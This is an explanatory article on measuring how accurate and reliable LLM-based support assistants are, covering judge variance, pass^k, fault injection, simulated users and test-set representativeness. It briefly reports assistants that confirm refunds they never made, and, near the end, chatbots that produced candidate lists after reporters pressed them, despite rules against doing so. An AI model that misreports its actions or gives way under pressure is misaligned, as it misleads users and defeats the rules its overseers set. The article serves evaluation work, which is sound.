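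Even when a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt often produces different replies, partly because computers round numbers. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests and the type of chip can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one scores higher. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the reply can differ too.

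*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware among the sources of variation that evaluators often overlook. Messing cites a study by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on numerical precision, the number of requests processed together and the hardware.

The model may also change. Messing notes that the MT-Bench code names its judge without fixing the version, so the same name can refer to different models over time. The shop should repeat some cases at different times of day and on different days to see how stable its results are, because ten runs in the same minute may all happen under the same server conditions. It should also record exact model versions where the provider offers them.

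Setting the judge's temperature to zero does less harm than changing the assistant's temperature, because customers never see the judge's verdicts. But a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Stanford AIMS Lab compares a consistent but inaccurate judge to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

### Reporting the best of several configurations

Variation between configurations also gives evaluators a way to inflate a score, deliberately or by accident. Suppose the shop tries nine configurations, each with a different judge and wording, and reports the highest result. If only the scoring differs, the assistant is equally good in all nine. The expected inflation is:

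expected inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

K is the number of configurations and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. The first term is the average of the largest of K independent draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.5 for nine draws. With the variances in the shop's pilot, σ is about 4 points, so the best of nine would overstate the result by about 6 points. Adding cases would hardly reduce this overstatement, since most of σ comes from the judges and wordings.

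Messing estimated this effect for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Before launching Llama 4, its developer tested 27 private variants there and published only the best score. Using 4,676 of the leaderboard's comparisons, Messing calculated how many rating points a developer could expect to gain from choosing the best of 27 equally good variants:

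- 45 points with human votes;
- 56 points with one judge and one wording in place of the voters;
- 32 points with three judges and five wordings.

With as many votes as a typical model has at launch, the projected gains fall to 10, 41 and 7 points. More votes remove most of the luck from human voting, but a single judge's quirks remain, and a developer can keep trying variants until one happens to suit that judge.

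The shop can avoid the problem by choosing its scoring configuration before it sees any results, or by reporting the average across all the configurations it tried. If it wants to pick the judge that agrees best with staff, it can use one set of replies to choose the judge and report the score on another.

### When the application has one fixed configuration

The natural objection is that the shop will launch one assistant, with one model, one set of instructions and one temperature. Customers will never use the other configurations, so including them in the margin of error seems irrelevant.

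For some factors, this objection is right. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models and six harnesses (scaffolds) on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Once Messing allowed for differences between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16. That result matters to someone choosing a model for software they haven't built yet, but a company that has already chosen its harness should test only with that harness.

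The objection fails for the judge, because the judge isn't part of the assistant. Customers receive the same reply about the kettle whether judge A or judge B scores it later, so a gap between the two judges' scores can only be uncertainty in the measurement. The shop can sort its factors by asking whether customers will meet the variation:

| Factor | Do customers meet its variation? | What the shop should do |
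|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, tools and temperature | No, while the assistant stays the same | Test with the launch settings |
| Differences between runs of the assistant | Yes | Keep them in the test |
| Changes in the provider's servers or model | Yes, over time | Repeat some cases on different days |
| Judge, its instructions and its settings | No | Vary them and average the scores |
| Instructions for a simulated customer | No | Vary them and average the scores |

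Customers' own wording also varies, and tests with paraphrased requests can measure its effect.

The distinction affects how the shop should use repetition. It can have three judges vote on whether a reply is correct, because the vote improves the measurement without changing the reply. It shouldn't run the assistant three times and score the majority answer, unless the live assistant also picks its answer that way. If the assistant gives the right refund amount in 70% of runs, independently each time, the majority of three will be right 78% of the time, but a customer who asks once still has a 30% chance of getting a wrong amount.

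Whether a factor should be fixed or varied in the test depends on the conclusion the shop wants to draw. If the shop's output filter uses judge A to block bad replies, that judge is part of the assistant and should be tested as deployed, with other judges scoring the result. Averaging those judges' scores won't remove a bias they share, and the shop needs human labels to detect it. If the marketing team rewrites the shop's instructions every month, a forecast for the whole year has to allow for the effect of those rewrites, which the shop can estimate by testing several plausible versions now.

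## The case for measuring consistency and resilience

Averaging over judges and wordings gives the shop a better estimate of how often its assistant succeeds. But a customer who wants a refund needs the right answer that one time, even if they misspell the product and the refund tool is slow. Rabanser and colleagues would therefore measure consistency, which is how closely the results of repeated trials of the same case agree, and resilience, which is the ability to keep working acceptably, or recover, when inputs, tools or other conditions go wrong.

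Suppose two assistants each succeed in 90% of trials. The first always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has an independent 10% chance of failing each trial on every task. If staff run every task eight times, the first assistant succeeds in all eight trials on 90% of the tasks. The second is expected to do so on 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of them.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks are easier to manage. If the steady assistant always fails on international returns, the shop can send those questions to staff. The shop can't do this with the erratic assistant, because it might fail on any question.

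The erratic assistant is more useful when someone can recognise a good result and discard the others. A programmer whose tests catch faulty code can ask again, and at least one of eight attempts will almost certainly work. The steady assistant would still fail on a tenth of tasks however often the programmer asked. A customer usually can't tell when an answer about the returns deadline is wrong, so the shop should care more about whether the assistant is right every time.

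### Success on every trial

The benchmark paper *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. For a task with c successes in n trials, the estimate of pass^k is:

(ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n trials)

If the assistant passes a case in 8 of 10 trials, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four trials contain no failure, so pass^4 is 33%. Raising the pass rate to the fourth power would give 41%, and this shortcut overstates the true figure on average.

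Staff have to calculate pass^k for each case before averaging. In the earlier example of 200 cases, 160 always pass, 10 always fail and 30 pass 60% of the time. The average is 89% and pass^8 is 80%. Calculating 0.89⁸ from the average alone would give 39%. Published results often don't allow the right calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run.

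The value of k should reflect how people use the application. For example, if eight different customers ask about the same kettle fault in a week, pass^8 estimates the chance that all of them get a correct answer.

Each trial also has to start from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formula assumes earlier attempts leave outside systems unchanged. If the assistant refunds the kettle in the first trial, it should refuse to refund it again in the second, so staff have to restore the test copy of the shop's database between trials.

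Repeating cases did little to improve the precision of the shop's average score, but it is the only way to measure consistency. The shop could limit the number of runs to 320 by repeating only 40 representative cases, eight times each. Even if a case passed all eight times, it could still fail often enough to matter for refunds.

Another measure, outcome consistency, does not depend on whether the result was right. For a case with pass rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the assistant always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. The steady assistant scores 1 and the erratic one 0.64. An assistant that gets everything wrong also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. It also comes out too high when there are few trials. With five trials per case, an assistant that passes at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

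### Worst groups and severe failures

A worst-group score is the lowest success rate among the groups of cases. The shop's assistant passed 95% of simple questions and 65% of refund disputes, so its worst-group score was 65%. A manager who saw only the overall rate of 89% might miss the poor result on refund disputes.

However, the lowest of many scores will be low partly by chance. Suppose staff split 198 cases into 18 groups of 11, and the assistant's true success rate is 89% in every group. The chance that at least one group will score 8 out of 11 (73%) or worse is still 88%. The shop can avoid being misled by such results by choosing a few large groups in advance and running new cases in any group that looks weak.

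Failures on the same task can also differ enormously in severity. For *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write a program for the same data-analysis task 20 times. Three of the programs failed to run. Eight did about as well as middling entries by human experts in a 2016 competition. Two others ran but produced typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. A test that checked only whether the program ran would have counted those two as successes and given the model a score of 85%.

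Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency and severity of rule-breaking in one formula:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

They set severity at 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Twenty low-severity violations in 200 tasks therefore give a safety score of 0.975, the same as five high-severity ones. The shop would consider five payments to strangers worse than 20 refunds a few pence short, so it should report the number of failures at each level of severity as well as any combined score.

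### Has reliability risen with accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* borrows its framework from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures:

| Dimension | What the study measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests |
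| Predictability | Whether the application's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a combined score |
| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The study excluded the other 24 airline tasks, which contained errors such as wrong answer keys. The models then repeated the tasks with rewordings, faults and format changes.

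Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. The overall reliability score, which averages every dimension except safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often solved it on some attempts and failed on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Part of this lag may come from the measure. If a better model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the model has become more useful. A measure that rewards correct answers, such as pass^k, would not fall for that reason. But the formula doesn't fully explain the slow progress, because the ability to predict failures also stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

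That result matters to a shop that wants its assistant to pass doubtful cases to staff. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. But an assistant that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every reply doesn't show staff which replies to check. On τ-bench, newer models were somewhat better at telling their correct replies from their incorrect ones. They also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

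Most models handled tool faults and format changes well but did worse when a request was reworded, especially on GAIA. The result for faults is weaker than it looks, because few of the injected faults would have made a call fail. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published procedure the software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten would persist through all three retries, so roughly 2% of calls would fail.

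The study used one scaffold per benchmark. It included only 26 airline tasks, so each task counts for almost four percentage points. Developers have since released stronger models.

### Humanity's First Exam

A more recent test covers those models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, which might change the names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. Some variants have a different correct answer, but all require the same skill.

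The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The main measure is much stricter, requiring success on all four questions in a family, four times each. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%. The table gives results for four of the 18 models, with the strict measure in the last three columns:

| Model | Single try | All 16 runs | Maths and algorithms | Vision |
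|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |

Much of the fall occurs because any measure that requires 16 successes in a row magnifies small error rates. If every run had an independent 97% chance of success, only 61% of families would pass. The top models did far better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. On average across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

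The variants still exposed weaknesses that repetition alone would have missed. When one of the 12 best models failed within a family, it usually had trouble with exactly one question and solved the other three every time. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, so a test containing only one of the other versions would not have shown the weakness.

This test suggests that reliability follows accuracy, contrary to Rabanser and colleagues' study. The 18 models rank in almost the same order by single-try accuracy as by the strict measure, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. However, the strict measure includes accuracy, whereas Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate reliability from accuracy. An evaluator choosing between these models would therefore learn little more from the strict ranking than from the ordinary one, but would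 learn a good deal from the strict scores about how often the chosen model will fail users.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had already got wrong, so the 86% isn't an estimate for everyday questions. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which hardly matter for a text-only assistant but would matter if customers sent photographs of broken kettles. Individual raters, working without tools, answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated tries.

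Strict measures also magnify mistakes in scoring. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of correct answers, independently each time, a perfect application would pass all 16 runs only 85% of the time. The shop should therefore read every failed answer before it reports a figure like this for its own assistant.

### A resilience test for the support assistant

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them to happen. Software engineers have long caused faults on purpose, a practice called fault injection, and the shop could do the same with its refund tool. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines fault injection with repeated runs and altered inputs in one test of applications that use tools.

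The shop's version might use five disturbances:

| Disturbance | Expected behaviour | Recovery measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, abbreviations and sentence fragments | Makes the same decision as for a clean message, perhaps after one question | Share of cases with the right decision, and extra messages needed |
| No page on international returns | Tells the customer it can't find the rule and calls in staff | Share of replies that do so without inventing a rule |
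| Two conflicting returns policies | Applies the policy in force if the pages are dated, and otherwise calls in staff | Share of replies that do so |
| One timeout of the refund tool | Checks whether the money has gone before trying again | Share of trials with exactly one correct refund, and time taken |
| New model version | Makes the same correct decisions as before | Cases lost and gained, and time needed to switch back |

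To create noisy input, staff can have a language model rewrite each message in the style of a hurried customer. A simulated customer that continues the conversation should keep writing in that style. Rabanser and colleagues gave their simulated customers style instructions because otherwise only the opening message would match the rewording.

The test with no returns page follows IMDA's suggestion of running an application with and without one of its components. The expected result has to change because the assistant can no longer find the rule. If staff scored its replies against the original answer, they would fail a reply that correctly said "I can't find that" and pass a lucky guess.

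The timeout needs an even more careful definition, because a refund tool can time out before or after it pays. The shop should test both cases, since an assistant that automatically tries again after the payment has gone through will pay twice. The final reply won't reveal a double payment, so staff should compare the test database with its expected state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) takes this approach for 507 business tasks, running each one 20 times and failing any trial that makes an unwanted extra change.

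The last disturbance can happen without the shop doing anything. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because requests for it had started going to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The shop can likewise report resistance to hostile input as the difference between the scores on ordinary and hostile versions of the same cases.

### Comparing disturbed and normal runs

Disturbing only the cases that the assistant has already passed exaggerates the damage. With the 200 cases described earlier, a first run would pass about 178, including 18 of the 30 that each pass 60% of the time. If staff reran those 178 without any disturbance, only about 171 would pass. The shop should choose its cases before seeing any results and run each one under both normal and disturbed conditions.

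Suppose it takes 20 refund cases and runs each five times normally and five times with a timeout:

| Outcome of 100 trials | Normal | Timeout |
|---|---|---|
| One correct refund | 92 | 74 |
| No refund, and the assistant admits this and calls in staff | 7 | 20 |
| No refund, but the assistant confirms one | 1 | 4 |
| Two refunds | 0 | 2 |

The success rate falls by 18 points, so the assistant keeps 74/92, or 80%, of its normal performance. The other rows show that most of the extra failures are harmless handovers, but that harmful outcomes rise from one to six.

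These 100 pairs of trials come from 20 cases, so a confidence interval for the drop has to treat each case as a cluster. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a simple method for a similar comparison. The computer draws 20 cases at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the trials of each drawn case under both conditions. It then recalculates the difference, repeats the whole process 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

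Staff should also check that each fault happened. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found that 55 of their 450 runs with fault injection contained no fault, in some cases because the application never called a tool. Excluding those runs increased the average drop in task-completion scores from 60% to 67%.

### Are the disturbances fair?

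A tester can make any application fail by choosing harsh enough conditions, so a drop in performance under stress may reflect the tester's choices more than the application's quality. The shop can address this by basing each disturbance on evidence that it happens in practice. It can copy misspellings from helpdesk emails, take timeout lengths from the refund tool's error log, and use two policies that actually overlapped.

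Iannillo and colleagues studied failures of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They used 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in public software projects to work out how often people reported each type of fault and whether it went away by itself. They then injected faults in the same proportions while two open-weight models attempted 25 tasks in three scaffolds. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model withstood faults no better than the smaller one.

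This is a much bigger effect than Rabanser and colleagues found, and the types of fault probably explain much of the difference. Their faults usually cleared after a retry. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, 91% of the faults were permanent, so once one struck, every later matching call failed too. No application can finish a task if the only tool for it stays broken, so some of the fall doesn't reflect a weakness in the application. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that public bug reports overrepresent persistent faults, and they call their mix of faults a stress profile. The mix reflects how often people report each fault, not how often it occurs in use.

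Realistic disturbances can still be unfair if they change the correct answer. One of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, from a stronger setting than the one used for their main results, rewords a request to fly with three checked bags. The new version mentions the three bags but omits that the passenger wants to check them in, which could affect the price. Their format changes include rewriting dates in the American style. At a British shop, a parcel delivered on "05/06" might have arrived in May or June, and the customer's right to a refund could depend on the month.

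Such mistakes are common even in careful work. Kelly and colleagues started their final audit with 251 families of questions that people had found easy and threw out 115 because of ambiguous wording, variants that changed the task, wrong reference answers or problems with automated scoring. The shop can guard against this by having two staff members answer each altered message without seeing the original. If either answer differs from the expected one, the case needs rewriting.

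Rewording may matter less when the shop is only choosing between versions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks and tested 34 models that are now old. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. Unnaturally tidy test messages are therefore a bigger concern when the shop wants to predict its success rate than when it wants to pick the better of two versions.

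Finally, the shop has to consider how often each disturbance occurs. If one refund request in 100 encounters a timeout, the 18-point drop lowers the overall success rate for refunds by only 0.18 points. In 10,000 requests, about two customers would be paid twice. But timeouts tend to cluster. If the refund tool is overloaded one afternoon, most customers who ask for a refund then may encounter a timeout, and the monthly average will barely change.

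## How to show that a test set represents real use

A test can differ from real use in more ways than how often timeouts occur. Its score supports a claim about real use only if someone knows how the test cases relate to what customers send. Evaluators disagree about whether cases that staff wrote for the test can support such a claim or whether it requires a sample of real conversations.

Data could settle much of this dispute. People who favour sampling should accept a built test set if its score, adjusted to the mix of real traffic, repeatedly predicts the result on a fresh random sample. A random sample alone should satisfy people who favour built cases if it exposes most of the serious failures that those cases found. A sample will rarely catch failures that happen once in 10,000 conversations, so the shop probably needs both. But if the manager wants to know the overall success rate,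 the built set needs stronger evidence to support it, because staff didn't choose its cases in a way that makes them representative of traffic.

### Comparing the cases with the traffic

The shop should first describe the target population precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a conversation belongs to it, for example "every conversation that a customer starts in the website's chat window over the next three months, in any language". "Customer queries" would be too vague because it doesn't specify whether messages from the phone app count.

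Staff then draw a random sample of recent conversations, mix them with the test cases and label everything by the same rules, ideally without knowing which is which. If staff labelled one set and a language model labelled the other, some of the differences would come from the labelling. The result might look like this:

| Feature | 200 test cases | 500 real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: refunds | 40% | 10% |
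| Intent: wants something done, not explained | 30% | 55% |
| Form: a single fact would answer it | 50% | 20% |
| Language: not English | 0% | 6% |
| Length: customer sends more than three messages | 5% | 30% |
| Difficulty: previous version fails | 15% | 24% |

The shop chose to over-represent refund cases when it drew up its coverage table, and it can correct for that later. The gap in the language row is more serious, because 30 of the 500 real conversations have no counterpart in the test set.

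A table like this can only show gaps in features that somebody thought to label. Staff should therefore also look for a test case that resembles each real conversation, and read the conversations that have no match. They would then find the long email chains from the courier, which don't appear in any row of the table.

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares questions that people asked chatbots about climate change with questions from a benchmark. The user questions were about 6,000 conversation openers from two public chat collections and a specialised climate service used by the French public. The benchmark questions were about 3,000 from ClimaQA, which language models had generated from textbooks. A language model labelled every question by topic, intent and expected form of answer.

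Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real questions, while climate policy and the energy transition barely appeared in the benchmark. About 60% of the benchmark was fact lookup, roughly 40 points more than in real use, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. The shares of different answer forms differed by up to 37 points. The three collections of real questions, by contrast, had very similar mixes of topics.

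Liu and colleagues then looked only at questions about atmospheric science, and the differences in intent and form remained, so correcting the topic shares would not have made this benchmark representative. They studied only one family of benchmark questions, and people who agree to share their chats may be unusual. They also compared questions, not scores, so the study doesn't show how much the mismatch would mislead someone who relied on the benchmark.

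They also found that questions posted to climate forums on Reddit covered much the same topics as questions to chatbots, although the intents differed more. A shop that has no logs yet might therefore get a fair first estimate of the topics from forum posts about its products, but a poorer one of what customers will want done.

### Why similar questions can differ in difficulty

Suppose one customer writes, "I got the kettle 29 days ago, can I return it?" Another writes, "I ordered the kettle the Friday before the bank holiday and it came the week after, can I return it?" Both messages have the same topic, intent and language, but the assistant can answer the first by comparing 29 days with the 30-day return limit. To answer the second, it has to find the order, work out the dates and know whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery.

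Evaluators can also use embeddings to compare whole sets of messages. An embedding is a list of numbers that software assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings can reveal differences between the sets that nobody thought to label. But embeddings mostly reflect subject and wording, and would probably place the two kettle messages close together.

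Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared the similarity between training and test prompts with model performance. They grouped English prompts from WildChat by month, by place and by type of user (how early people joined and how heavily they used the service), which gave 192 combinations of training and test groups. They further trained three small models on one group's prompts and the chatbot's replies to them, then tested the models on another group's prompts. They used GPT-4o to pick the better reply between each model and an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on prompts that included the tested group's.

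| What differed between the groups | Similarity of prompts | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, is based on embeddings, and random draws from the whole collection scored 0.96. By this measure, different types of user were far more alike than users in different places, but the models did equally badly in both cases. The time row can't be compared fairly with the others because its oracle was trained on every month up to the one in the test, and so shared much of its data with the model it was compared with.

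These percentages measure how often a model lost a comparison, not how much its accuracy fell, so a model could lose 87% of the time by giving slightly worse answers. Seegmiller and Preum also studied small models trained on a narrow set of users. The shop's rented model was trained on far more varied text, so its performance may drop less. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a high similarity score as proof of equal difficulty. A low score is more useful, as a warning, because in the comparisons over time, longer delays went with both less similar prompts and more losses.

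To compare difficulty, the shop has to run the same system, such as its previous version, on both sets. In the table above, that version failed 15% of the test cases but 24% of the real conversations.

### Reweighting by traffic

Where the topic shares are wrong but the cases within each topic are fair, a simple calculation corrects the score. Suppose a broadband company tests its support assistant on 100 cases from each of three topics:

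| Topic | Share of traffic | Pass rate | Share × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 70% | 96% | 67.2% |
| Technical | 20% | 88% | 17.6% |
| Complaints | 10% | 70% | 7.0% |

The assistant passes 254 of the 300 cases, or 84.7%. Weighting each pass rate by its share of traffic gives 67.2 + 17.6 + 7.0 = 91.8%. The weighted score is higher because most customers ask about billing, which the assistant handles well. Its standard error combines the uncertainty from each topic, with the weights squared:

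√(0.7² × 0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.2² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.1² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 1.6 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 89% to 95%. Testing equal numbers was about as precise here as a simple random sample of 300 conversations would have been. If only 20 of the company's cases had been about billing, with the same pass rates, the margin of error would have doubled to about six points, because 70% of the score would have depended on those 20 cases.

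The interval also treats the traffic shares as known, but they depend on whether the labelling rule counts a billing dispute as a complaint or as billing. A different rule could change the shares to 60%, 20% and 20%, and the score would then be 89.2%.

The mix of questions can also affect which model is chosen. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and skill, then drew 1,000-question tests from them in four ways, two of which copied the subject mixes of well-known evaluations. Across 15 open-weight models, a model's accuracy varied between the mixes by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. On questions selected for an imaginary legal chatbot, the top model from the general test came second to a smaller one.

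Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the test set, because there are no results to weight. Suppose 5% of the broadband company's customers write in Polish and the test set contains only English, so the 91.8% success rate applies only to the other 95%. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 87.2%, if the assistant fails every Polish request, to 92.2%, if it handles them all. If a fifth of customers were missing, the range would be 73% to 93%, before allowing for chance. Reporting this range is more honest than assuming that the missing customers resemble the rest.

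Weighting also cannot correct for cases that are unrealistic within their group. For example, staff may have written billing questions such as "When is my bill due?", while real customers paste in two bills and ask why they differ. If the assistant correctly handles only 86% of real billing requests, its overall success rate is 84.8%, seven points below the weighted score. Weighting makes this error larger because billing counts for 70% of the weighted score but only a third of the original.

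### Checking the score on fresh conversations

The company can check whether the test set represents real use by drawing a fresh random sample of conversations that nobody used to write cases or set weights. Suppose staff label 200 of them, using the same scoring rules as the test, and find that the assistant succeeded in 170, or 85%. This is 6.8 points below the test-set score of 91.8%. The gap has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so its interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, which excludes zero and indicates that the test set is too easy.

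Breaking the sample down by topic shows where:

| Topic | Test cases | Fresh conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 96% | 120 of 140 (86%) |
| Technical | 88% | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Complaints | 70% | 15 of 20 (75%) |

Staff should rewrite the billing cases, perhaps starting from the 20 failures, and then check the new set on another fresh sample.

A small check can miss a problem. If staff had labelled only 50 conversations and found 44 successes (88%), the gap of 3.8 points would have had an interval from about −6 to +13. That range is consistent with both perfect agreement and a badly misleading test. The company should decide beforehand how large a gap it can tolerate, say five points, and call the test set representative only if the whole interval lies within that limit. It should also repeat the check on later versions, because errors in different topics may cancel out for one version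 but not for the next.

### Synthetic cases and simulated users

In research on simulated customers, errors have already cancelled out and made average success rates look fairly close. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The study based the levels on how often an application built on GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from never to always, so the application's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45%.

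The results at individual levels were much further apart. With people, the application succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and 39% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Luck probably explains part of the first gap, since a task can fail five times in a row without being impossible, but it doesn't explain the second.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the application's success rate on the full set of 115 retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76%.

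In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. An application built on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. About half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, three times the rate for people. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the application rarely had to ask for them.

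When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like a person on 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Another approach is to train the simulator on real users' messages. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users write wordier and more grammatical messages than real ones and are more easily satisfied, and that UserLM, which was trained this way, comes closer to real behaviour. On the customer-service tasks, however, UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent, and it scored only 62 for similarity. The best simulator scored 76, and one batch of people compared with another scored about 93.

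Simulation can also hide differences between groups of customers. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the application succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 33%, though the second group had only 22 participants. The simulated customer also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Chen in which simulated customers understated the real differences between groups. A shop that tests only with simulated customers could therefore miss that its assistant serves some people much worse than others.

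Single synthetic messages have the same weakness, but they are a cheap way to cover many situations. The testers of Singapore's health assistant noticed that their prompts didn't resemble what users type. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing applications broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each area, and reporting whether both methods rank the applications the same way. That seems the best use of a limited budget. But the people in both studies were playing a role, like the testers in a field test, so the shop still needs real conversations to estimate its success rate.

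### Matching the test conditions

A realistic test message can still get an unrealistic reply if it reaches the model by a different route than users' messages do. Testers often use an API, which lets software send requests directly to a model, because working through a chat window is slow and costly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that people who use chatbots don't encounter the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, and cites research in which the same prompts drew different replies through the API and in users' own ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots personalise their answers.

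Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, companies and testers argued about whether tests of chatbots reflected real use. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by NPR, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time. Anthropic replied that the testers ran part of the test through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

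Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an election pop-up, which Anthropic announced in 2024, that sent users of the Claude chatbot to a voting-information website. A test through the API would have missed this safeguard completely. But the testers' comparison of the API with the web version is the right kind of evidence, and even a small comparison would be somewhat informative. Suppose they asked 60 questions and got 20 wrong answers through the API. If the web version had been wrong only one time in ten, as ChatGPT was, they would have seen about six wrong answers and could hardly have called the results comparable. They could have missed a fall from 20 to 16, however. The interface therefore probably doesn't explain most of Claude's errors, though it may explain some.

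NPR's test raised the older dispute about whether constructed test cases represent real use. Its reporters pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for, and four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts. OpenAI objected that the experiment wasn't representative of how most voters use ChatGPT, and Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Both points concern how often such lists appear, and neither refutes NPR's finding that a rule against recommending candidates can fail when a user presses the chatbot.

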